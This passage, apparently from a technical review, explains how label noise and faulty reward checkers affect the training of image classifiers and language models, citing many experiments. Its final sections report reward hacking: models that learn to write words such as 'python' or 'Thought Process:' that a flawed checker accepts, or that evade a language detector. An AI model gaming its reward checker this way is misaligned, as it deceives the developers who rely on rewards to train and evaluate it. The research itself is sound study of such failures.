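Noise also reduces the advantage of the intended feature in a network that can memorise exceptions. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples on which the features agree and 100 counterexamples. With clean labels, a network that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 100 counterexamples, while one that uses the intended feature has nothing to memorise. With 20% of labels flipped, the shortcut leaves 280 exceptions and the intended feature leaves 220. With 40% flipped, the numbers are 460 and 440, so switching to the intended feature barely reduces how much the network has to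 memorise.

### Why the share can still affect training time

The ideal learner's evidence depends only on the number of counterexamples, but a network trained in small steps averages over all its examples, so the share of counterexamples can also affect how fast it learns. Suppose a simple model with one weight for each feature already relies on the shortcut alone. On examples where the features agree, its output has settled at the balance point ln((1−η)/η), so these examples no longer change the weights on average. On a counterexample, its output has the same magnitude but the wrong sign.

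With the logistic loss, a clean counterexample then pushes the network towards the intended feature with strength 1−η, and a flipped one pushes it back with strength η. The average push per counterexample is

(1−η)² − η² = 1−2η.

Label noise of 40% therefore reduces the push per counterexample to a fifth of its strength with clean labels. The total push at each step is the push per counterexample multiplied by the share of counterexamples in the data. In this model, that share determines how fast the network leaves the shortcut, and the number of counterexamples determines how reliable the direction of the push is. Both matter if training stops after a fixed number of steps. The model leaves out memorisation, which can remove the push altogether once the network has stored the counterexamples.

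Chiang (2021) measured such an effect on training time with clean labels in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*. Chiang trained linear networks on fresh examples that had a simple but unreliable feature and an always reliable one with 50 possible values. A one-layer network needed about 3,680 steps to reach perfect accuracy when the simple feature was wrong 4% of the time, but only 1,420 when it was wrong 25% of the time. With counterexamples about six times as common, the network learned 2.6 times as fast.

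Testing these calculations would require an experiment that varies both the flip rate and the number of counterexamples. Paren's parity experiments with two rules come close to this, but the better rule was right whenever the two disagreed, so the counterexamples were never mislabelled. Several image experiments vary the flip rate but keep the set of counterexamples fixed. Qiao and Low (2024) may come closer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) cites their work for the claim that label errors can do substantial damage when the shortcut is strong.

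### Searching for counterexamples among the errors

Developers often do not know which training examples are counterexamples, and labelling the background of every photograph is expensive. Several methods therefore look for counterexamples among the network's mistakes. If a network relies on the background, the photographs it misclassifies should mostly show ducks in fields and sparrows over water. The developer can then retrain the network with more weight on the misclassified photographs.

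This works well when the labels are mostly clean. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) introduced SELF, which retrains only a network's last layer, using examples that the network misclassifies or on which its predictions differ from those of an earlier version saved during training. They tested it on Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the network classifies least accurately. The version based on differing predictions scored 93.0%, against 81.9% for ordinary training on class-balanced data. It used background labels only to choose settings.

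Flipped labels undermine this search because they also look like mistakes. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, including 240 counterexamples. The table gives the errors, measured against the given labels, of a hypothetical network that uses only the background.

| Flip rate η | Clean counterexamples among the errors | Flipped examples among the errors | Share of errors that are counterexamples |
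|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 32% |
| 20% | 192 | 911 | 17% |
| 30% | 168 | 1,367 | 11% |

Half of the errors come from flipped labels once the flip rate reaches the share of counterexamples, which is 5% in this dataset. Flipped counterexamples are not among the errors, because their labels match the background.

A network that resists memorising noise does not solve this problem. As Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, such a network still predicts the true labels of flipped examples, so they all count as errors. Learning a feature despite noise is an advantage in most of the earlier experiments, but here it fills the list of suspected counterexamples with flipped examples.

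Stromberg and colleagues measured the damage by retraining the last layer of networks on noisy labels, after the earlier layers had learned their features from clean labels. They compared SELF with RAD, which gives extra weight to the examples that a strongly regularised classifier misclassifies but also keeps the other examples.

| Method on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
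|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after correcting labels by neighbours | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Extra weight for rare groups, with groups known | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |

SELF's accuracy collapsed because this version keeps only the misclassified examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have flipped labels. An accuracy of 7.6% is far worse than guessing, so the retrained layer had learned to give the wrong answer for at least one group. Training on mostly wrong labels would produce this result.

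When the method knew which images belonged to the rare groups (last row of the table), worst-group accuracy stayed at about 85% even with 30% of labels flipped. The noise had therefore not removed the evidence for the intended feature, and SELF and RAD failed mainly because of how they selected examples. The size of the failure also varied between datasets. On coloured digits, RAD lost fewer than five percentage points at 30% flips, but on photographs of celebrities its worst-group accuracy fell to zero at 20%.

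### Correcting labels or avoiding the loss

The neighbour method corrects labels before the search begins. For each image, it finds the most similar images in the network's inner representation and replaces the image's label with the majority label among them. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, most of an image's neighbours will usually have the right label. The method needs a representation in which images of the same class lie close together, and the networks of Stromberg and colleagues had this because they were trained on clean labels.

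Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, removed this advantage by adding noise to the whole training process. With 30% flips on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for RAD with neighbour correction fell to 69%, compared with the 87% that Stromberg and colleagues had reported. Group DRO, which focuses on the group with the highest loss, fell from 91% to 52% even though it was given each example's group. So identifying the counterexamples is not always enough if the method still uses the loss to set their weights.

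Their own method, POTER, does not use the loss to choose examples. It starts from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and takes the counterexamples in it as a reference. It then compares each training image with reference images that have the same given label, using features from a pretrained network. Images that resemble the reference get more weight:

wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ).

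Here fᵢ measures how much harder the training set would be to match to the reference if image i had more weight, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. A landbird on land with the flipped label "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. A waterbird on water also gets little weight, because the reference contains no images like it. With 30% of labels flipped, this method kept worst-group accuracy at 85% on Waterbirds and 78% on the celebrity photographs.

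Jo and colleagues also tested flips that affected only the rare groups. As the flip rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60% on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for RAD with neighbour correction fell from 88% to 7.5%. Those groups contain only about 5% of the training images, so even a 60% flip rate made only about 3% of all labels wrong. But at that rate most of the counterexamples had the label that the background predicts, so the training labels favoured the shortcut in every group. POTER still reached 78%, but only because its clean reference set supplied the missing information.

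*Group-robust Sample Reweighting* also relies on a carefully labelled set with known groups. It weights the other training examples by their estimated influence on the network's performance. It gave almost all the mislabelled examples from rare groups weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of labels were corrupted.

Methods that remove label noise can mistake clean counterexamples for wrong labels. Many discard examples with a high loss on the assumption that their labels are wrong, but clean counterexamples also have a high loss for as long as the network relies on the shortcut. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a high loss threshold lets in wrong labels, while a low one excludes correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn. The paper proposes tracking how the network's predictions for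 each example change during training, which can help distinguish wrong labels from hard examples when their losses are similar. Without such a check, filtering by loss may remove the only examples that show the shortcut to be wrong.

### Memorised flips under changed conditions

Even if a network has learned the intended feature, memorising flipped labels can make it less reliable when conditions change. It memorises these labels using details irrelevant to the task, called nuisance features. The effects of these features may largely cancel on ordinary test data, but a new camera or location can shift many of the features at once.

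Networks that do better on ordinary test data usually do better under changed conditions too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that memorised label noise can reverse this relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the geographic region was a shortcut for the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among the networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on ordinary test images had lower accuracy on images without the added shortcut. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, in networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training had stopped early.

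The effect also appeared on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. The two accuracies rose together with 0% or 15% of labels flipped, but moved in opposite directions with 20% or 25% flipped. Accuracy under changed conditions was roughly 85% to 88% with clean labels and 40% to 44% with 25% flipped, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

The results on digits may overstate the effect of ordinary label noise. Sanyal and colleagues describe flipping the labels first and then choosing each digit's colour to match its label. If the colour matches the flipped label, noise makes the digit's shape, the intended feature, a worse predictor of the given labels but doesn't affect how well the colour predicts them. Even an ideal learner would then prefer the colour once the colour predicts more of the given labels than the shape does. In the earlier calculation, however,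 the flips are independent of both features.

In a linear model, many small effects can add up. Sanyal and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns weights to some signal features and to k nuisance features, where the change in conditions affects only the nuisance features. Suppose a correctly classified input has an output of 3, and 40 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1. If the new conditions move each of these features by one unit in the harmful direction, the output falls by 4 to −1 and the predicted class changes, even though no single weight is large.

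They prove that, under certain conditions, the new conditions change a correct answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

The nuisance weights lie between τ and M in size, and γ measures how far the change pushes against them on average. σ limits the change's random variation, and C is the largest output on the side being considered. The bound applies when the outputs are no larger than τγk. With the other quantities fixed, the risk therefore grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. Sanyal and colleagues also show that memorising noise can force some nuisance weights to be large in one kind of linear classifier that fits all its training labels.

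Simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features tested the account. Larger training sets contained more flipped labels, so the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on ordinary test data but fell under changed conditions, whereas both accuracies rose when the labels were clean.

Two details limit what the simulations imply about large datasets. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy under changed conditions was already close to 50%, so it could fall by only a few percentage points. With 5% flipped, it fell further, from roughly 70% to 60%. The training sets also had at most a few hundred examples, about as many as there were features. A linear classifier with far more examples than features cannot memorise all the flipped labels, so the decline need not continue as the dataset grows. Large neural networks can often memorise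 flipped labels even in large datasets, so the satellite experiment is more relevant to them.

Average accuracy can also hide such reversals. In *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks that test networks under changed conditions. They looked for groups of similar images on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups even where those networks did better on the test set as a whole, and some of the groups made up more than half of the test set.

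## Language models trained on wrong answers or faulty rewards

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments picked one label from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and may need intermediate results. For example, it has to work out who Adam's mentor is before it can name the mentor's crush. Researchers can therefore look inside a model that has memorised a wrong answer and check whether it still computes the intermediate results that lead to the right one.

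Developers also train language models without labels, by rewarding those of their answers that a checker accepts. The checker's mistakes then take the place of wrong labels.

### First the right sums, then the wrong ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. The first was adding two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The training set had 40,000 sums, and 2%, 5% or 10% of them had wrong answers. The three rates gave similar results, so Du and colleagues focus on 5%, or 2,000 wrong sums. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true answer, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

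The training text for the second task stated single facts about invented people, such as that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It also contained 6,400 questions that combined two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The answer to 5% or 10% of these questions was a randomly chosen person. Another 1,600 questions tested whether the model could combine facts for itself.

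The addition model had four layers and the relations model eight, both 256 units wide. Smaller models could not both memorise the wrong answers and answer unseen questions well. With four layers, the relations model answered only 68% of unseen questions correctly at 10% noise, and an addition model with eight layers but half the width could not memorise all the wrong sums.

The addition model learned to add before it memorised anything. By step 4,000 it gave the true first digit for nearly all of the 2,000 sums labelled with wrong answers, although it had never seen their true answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By step 12,000, after about 600 passes through the data, it reproduced almost all of the wrong answers and still answered almost all clean and unseen sums correctly. The relations model went through the same two stages, but in the first stage it did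 not give the true answer to every question labelled with a wrong one.

Liu and Lu saw the opposite order in modular addition, probably because its clean examples have less in common. In ordinary addition, sums whose numbers begin with the same digits usually have answers that begin with the same or a neighbouring digit. Du and colleagues note that a lookup table for the two leading digits would get the first digit of the answer right about half the time. Training on some clean sums therefore helps the network fit others from the start, as it does with clean photographs.

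Memorising the wrong sums barely reduced the models' accuracy on unseen sums, whereas the plain perceptron of Baygorrea and Gomes ended with an error close to the flip rate. But the highest noise rate tested on the models was 10%, and Du and colleagues expect them to stop generalising at higher rates.

### The right answer inside a memorised wrong one

Du and colleagues found that a model that had memorised wrong sums often worked out the right first digit and then replaced it, rather than recalling the wrong answer without adding. They passed each layer's activity directly through the model's final output step, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. One layer before the end, this gave the true first digit for about 50% of the memorised wrong sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly the rate of guessing. At the last layer, the figures were about 0%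 and 100%.

A simple classifier was trained on the activity of each layer in the relations model. At layer 5, it recovered the true person for more than 30% of the questions with memorised wrong answers, compared with 5% for guessing. A network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B design, which has half a billion weights, showed the same sequence when trained from scratch on the sums.

Memorisation overrides the correct answer mainly at the first digit. When the researchers gave the model the correct first digit of a sum whose wrong answer it had memorised, it completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly.

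These measurements show that the right answer is present, but they don't show that the model uses the same steps to recall the wrong one. Du and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in a layer's activity that identified the person in the middle (Drew, in the example), deleting them, and letting the model continue. The probability of the memorised answer fell substantially, most of all with deletion at layer 2, even though recalling an arbitrary answer to a familiar question should not require identifying Drew. The probability of the right answer to unseen questions fell more.

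As a control, the researchers deleted a random direction or the average one. This is a somewhat weak control, because identifying one person among twenty can take up to twenty directions, and deleting that many could do more damage regardless of what they encode. However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The researchers traced which connections mattered for each kind of answer, and those for unseen questions were largely a subset of those for memorised ones.

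They also disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits made the model much worse at predicting the first digit of unseen sums, but harmed its predictions for memorised sums less. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed predictions for memorised sums about as much as before, but hardly affected those for unseen sums. The memory of a wrong sum therefore depends on several parts of the input, and losing one part weakens it without erasing it. This is partly to be expected, since thousands of sums share the same leading digits.

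In the addition model, the neurons that add also store the exceptions, as in Liu and Lu's ReLU networks. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Early in training, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. At the end of training it still had roughly this pattern, but its response to this example had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the early responses in the upper layers, the model lost much of its memory of the wrong sums but still added unseen numbers perfectly.

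### Fine-tuning on flipped labels

Du and colleagues trained their models from scratch so that nothing learned earlier could interfere. Developers more often fine-tune, continuing to train a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Such a model may already have the feature it needs, in which case the new labels only have to connect that feature to the right output.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a model with 395 million weights to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a message. A larger language model had written the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. Fine-tuning on clean labels raised accuracy from 69.4% to 86.9%. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, but flipping 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and flipping 40% lowered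 it by 8.7.

These losses are close to what the correlation argument predicts. With 40% flips, the model scored about as well as it had with 450 clean examples, so noise raised the number of examples needed about sixfold. With 20% flips, the factor was about 2.5. Most test questions had three options, and for three options the multi-class formula predicts factors of 6.3 at 40% flips and 2.0 at 20%. The comparison is rough because Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once and smaller training sets also received fewer training steps.

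Systematic label errors reduced accuracy more than random ones, as they did with images. Changing 20% of labels to the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random flips at the same rate. Khan and Misri used the test examples to choose these pairs of options, which may exaggerate the difference.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three language models trained to tell positive from negative reviews. Each was trained for three passes over 10,000 reviews, and the table gives its accuracy on 1,000 clean ones.

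| Model | Weights | Clean labels | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The table probably overstates the effect of random flips. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-2 scored the 75.5% shown in the table when the researchers flipped the 40% of labels with the most influence on training. It scored 82.3% when they chose the 40% at random.

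With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy also depends heavily on the random seed. Repeating the Llama-2 run with three other seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The model writes its answer as text, so it can score below 50% by writing something that is neither label. By the correlation argument, 10,000 reviews with 40% of their labels flipped at random carry as much evidence as 400 clean ones. The best run shows that this was enough, so the collapse came from the training process rather than a lack of evidence.

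The same paper replaces correct English-to-French translations with unrelated French sentences. When 40% of the translations were wrong, Llama-2's score on a standard measure of translation quality fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. The wrong answers were scattered over thousands of sentences, so no particular error was common. But in a question-answering task, Qwen2's score fell from 68 to 50, even though the wrong answers also came from all over the training set.

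In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or programming, of which 10% to 90% were correct and the rest were deliberately written to be wrong. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. The paper calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. GPT-4o already answered 96% to 100% of the test questions acceptably before fine-tuning, so this experiment mainly tests how easily wrong examples override a model's existing knowledge.

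### Rewards leave no list to memorise

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model writes several answers to each question. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or running a program against tests. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A checker can err by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive).

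In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, and each reward applies to one answer that the model may never write again. Random checker errors therefore give the model no fixed set of wrong rewards to memorise. If the answer key is wrong, however, the checker accepts the same wrong answer each time the question comes up, and the model can learn that answer much as it would learn a fixed wrong label.

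### Why the direction of learning depends on J

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random checker errors affect training. The true-positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference, J = T − F, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If an otherwise perfect checker flips each verdict with probability η, then T = 1−η and F = η, so J = 1−2η. Random flips therefore multiply the difference between the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers by 1−2η, the same factor by which they multiply a feature's correlation with two-class labels.

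Suppose the model answers a question wrongly with probability p. The average reward is

q = (1−p)T + pF = T − Jp.

A correct answer receives an average reward of T, which is Jp above the mean reward q, and a wrong answer receives F on average, which is J(1−p) below it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Rad and colleagues analysed, divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1−q)).

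The next step is to see how the rewards change the model. Write z for the log-odds of a wrong answer, ln(p/(1−p)). Making a wrong answer more likely raises z in proportion to 1−p, and making a correct one more likely lowers it in proportion to p. Weighting both effects by how often they occur and how far the rewards differ from average gives an average push on z of

p(1−p) · (−J(1−p)/σ) − (1−p)p · (Jp/σ) = −p(1−p) · J/σ.

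A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much. With a step size s, the probability of a wrong answer therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −s · J · p²(1−p)² / σ.

Everything on the right except J is positive, or zero when p is 0 or 1, so wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and replace the correct ones if J is negative. If J is zero, the average push is zero and the model only drifts at random. The formula also shows that a model that never answers a question correctly cannot improve on it, because it has no correct answers to reinforce.

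When J is above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns. If the model is right half of the time and the flips are symmetric, the speed is proportional to J, so a 40% flip rate makes learning five times slower. This applies only to the average update. With a few answers per question, individual updates vary a great deal, and a smaller J makes them less reliable.

Later in training, noise can slow learning much more than this. With a perfect checker, nearly all rewards are 1 once the model is nearly always right. Their standard deviation is then small, so dividing by it amplifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the rewards varied, which removes this amplification. The formula predicts that the error then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the training time. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as long with false negatives, but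 only about three times as long without them. Noise that only slows learning in theory can therefore lower accuracy in any run of fixed length.

Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. The model still improves if J is positive, but it improves less when J is smaller, however long training lasts.

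### Programming with an unreliable checker

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion weights, to write Python programs. Training made two passes over 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Unit tests determined whether each program was right, and the researchers flipped these verdicts at chosen rates. The table gives the share of 594 unseen problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the share was 12.8%.

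| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Unseen problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. The boundary between improvement and collapse is therefore at zero, as the formula predicts. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones, so the claim that both end at the same accuracy remains untested.

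False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The formula can account for this early in training, when most programs are wrong. At a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the first push is 2.3 times as strong with false negatives. The late-stage rates favour false positives, so false positives might do less harm than false negatives in a model that is already right most of the time.

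At J = −0.1, accuracy fell far faster than the formula predicts. Wrong answers should have spread about a tenth as fast as a perfect checker removes them, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while clean training raised it by only 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer programs that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these programs a reward of zero, which adds errors the researchers had not planned.

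Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found large differences in how much random noise models can tolerate. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. With 50% inverted, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points from random flips, in a setup with a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

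A model that improves under noisy rewards has not necessarily learned from them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points from entirely random rewards, for which J is zero, compared with 29 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In the programming experiment of Rad and colleagues, uninformative rewards improved performance by only 0.6 points.

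### Checker errors that a model can learn

The derivation assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Real checkers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer, which a model can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, on new problems each time. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

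Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. Systematic false negatives, where the checker rejects correct answers in a predictable way, also mostly delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

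False positives that followed a pattern did much more harm. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost all answers earned the same reward and learning stalled. Other checkers accepted every answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, training ended at 64.3% accuracy when the word was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

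The difference comes from what the models do when they use each word. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. To use the word "python", the models began writing code with made-up output, and the number in that output was usually wrong.

J cannot predict this collapse. These checkers still accepted every correct answer, so T was 1 and J was 1 − F, which is never negative. The formula therefore predicts no fall in accuracy. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain "python" and are all wrong, and that 20% of the others are right. The checker accepts the answers with "python", which make up 12% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.88, close to its maximum of 1. But an answer with "python" always gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0.2 on average. Writing the word is also much easier than getting the sum right, so training can spread it through all the answers.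 Every answer then gets a reward of 1, and the rewards no longer push the model towards correct answers.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and went with wrong answers. When a common phrase went with right answers, accuracy stopped rising but did not collapse. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers disappeared and did no harm. Rare phrases that went with right answers could spread along with those answers and stall learning later.

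When the researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the true answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended with lower accuracy. They attribute this to one-sided errors pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most stalled runs into slow ones, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded, and learned to combine it with correct answers.

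### How far this applies to real graders

Results on random noise carry over best to checkers that mainly reject correct answers, as rule-based checkers for mathematics usually do. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. A model can learn the format that the checker expects, but in one study final accuracy was still 51.8% with such errors, compared with 54.5% after they were repaired.

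Language models that act as judges are riskier than rule-based checkers because they accept wrong answers more often. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, which is one minus both error rates, was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. Random errors would only slow training, but some judges accept empty phrases, which a model can learn to produce. In one experiment, 94% of a model's answers became the words "Thought Process:".

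Not every false positive leads to this. Tests for short Python programs often accept faulty code, but in one experiment, training with such tests raised the reward without changing accuracy on unseen problems, and the errors did not spread over 800 steps. The faults in those tests apparently gave the model no easy pattern to produce. Wrong answer keys can also lower accuracy gradually. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers the model had given. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

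To apply the random-noise results to a particular grader, one therefore has to know which answers it misgrades and whether the model can easily write more of them. Measuring J once, on a fixed set of answers, is not enough because the answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. That comparison used different models and did not follow one through training, but if a single model's mistakes also become more convincing as it improves, J will fall even though the judge stays the same.
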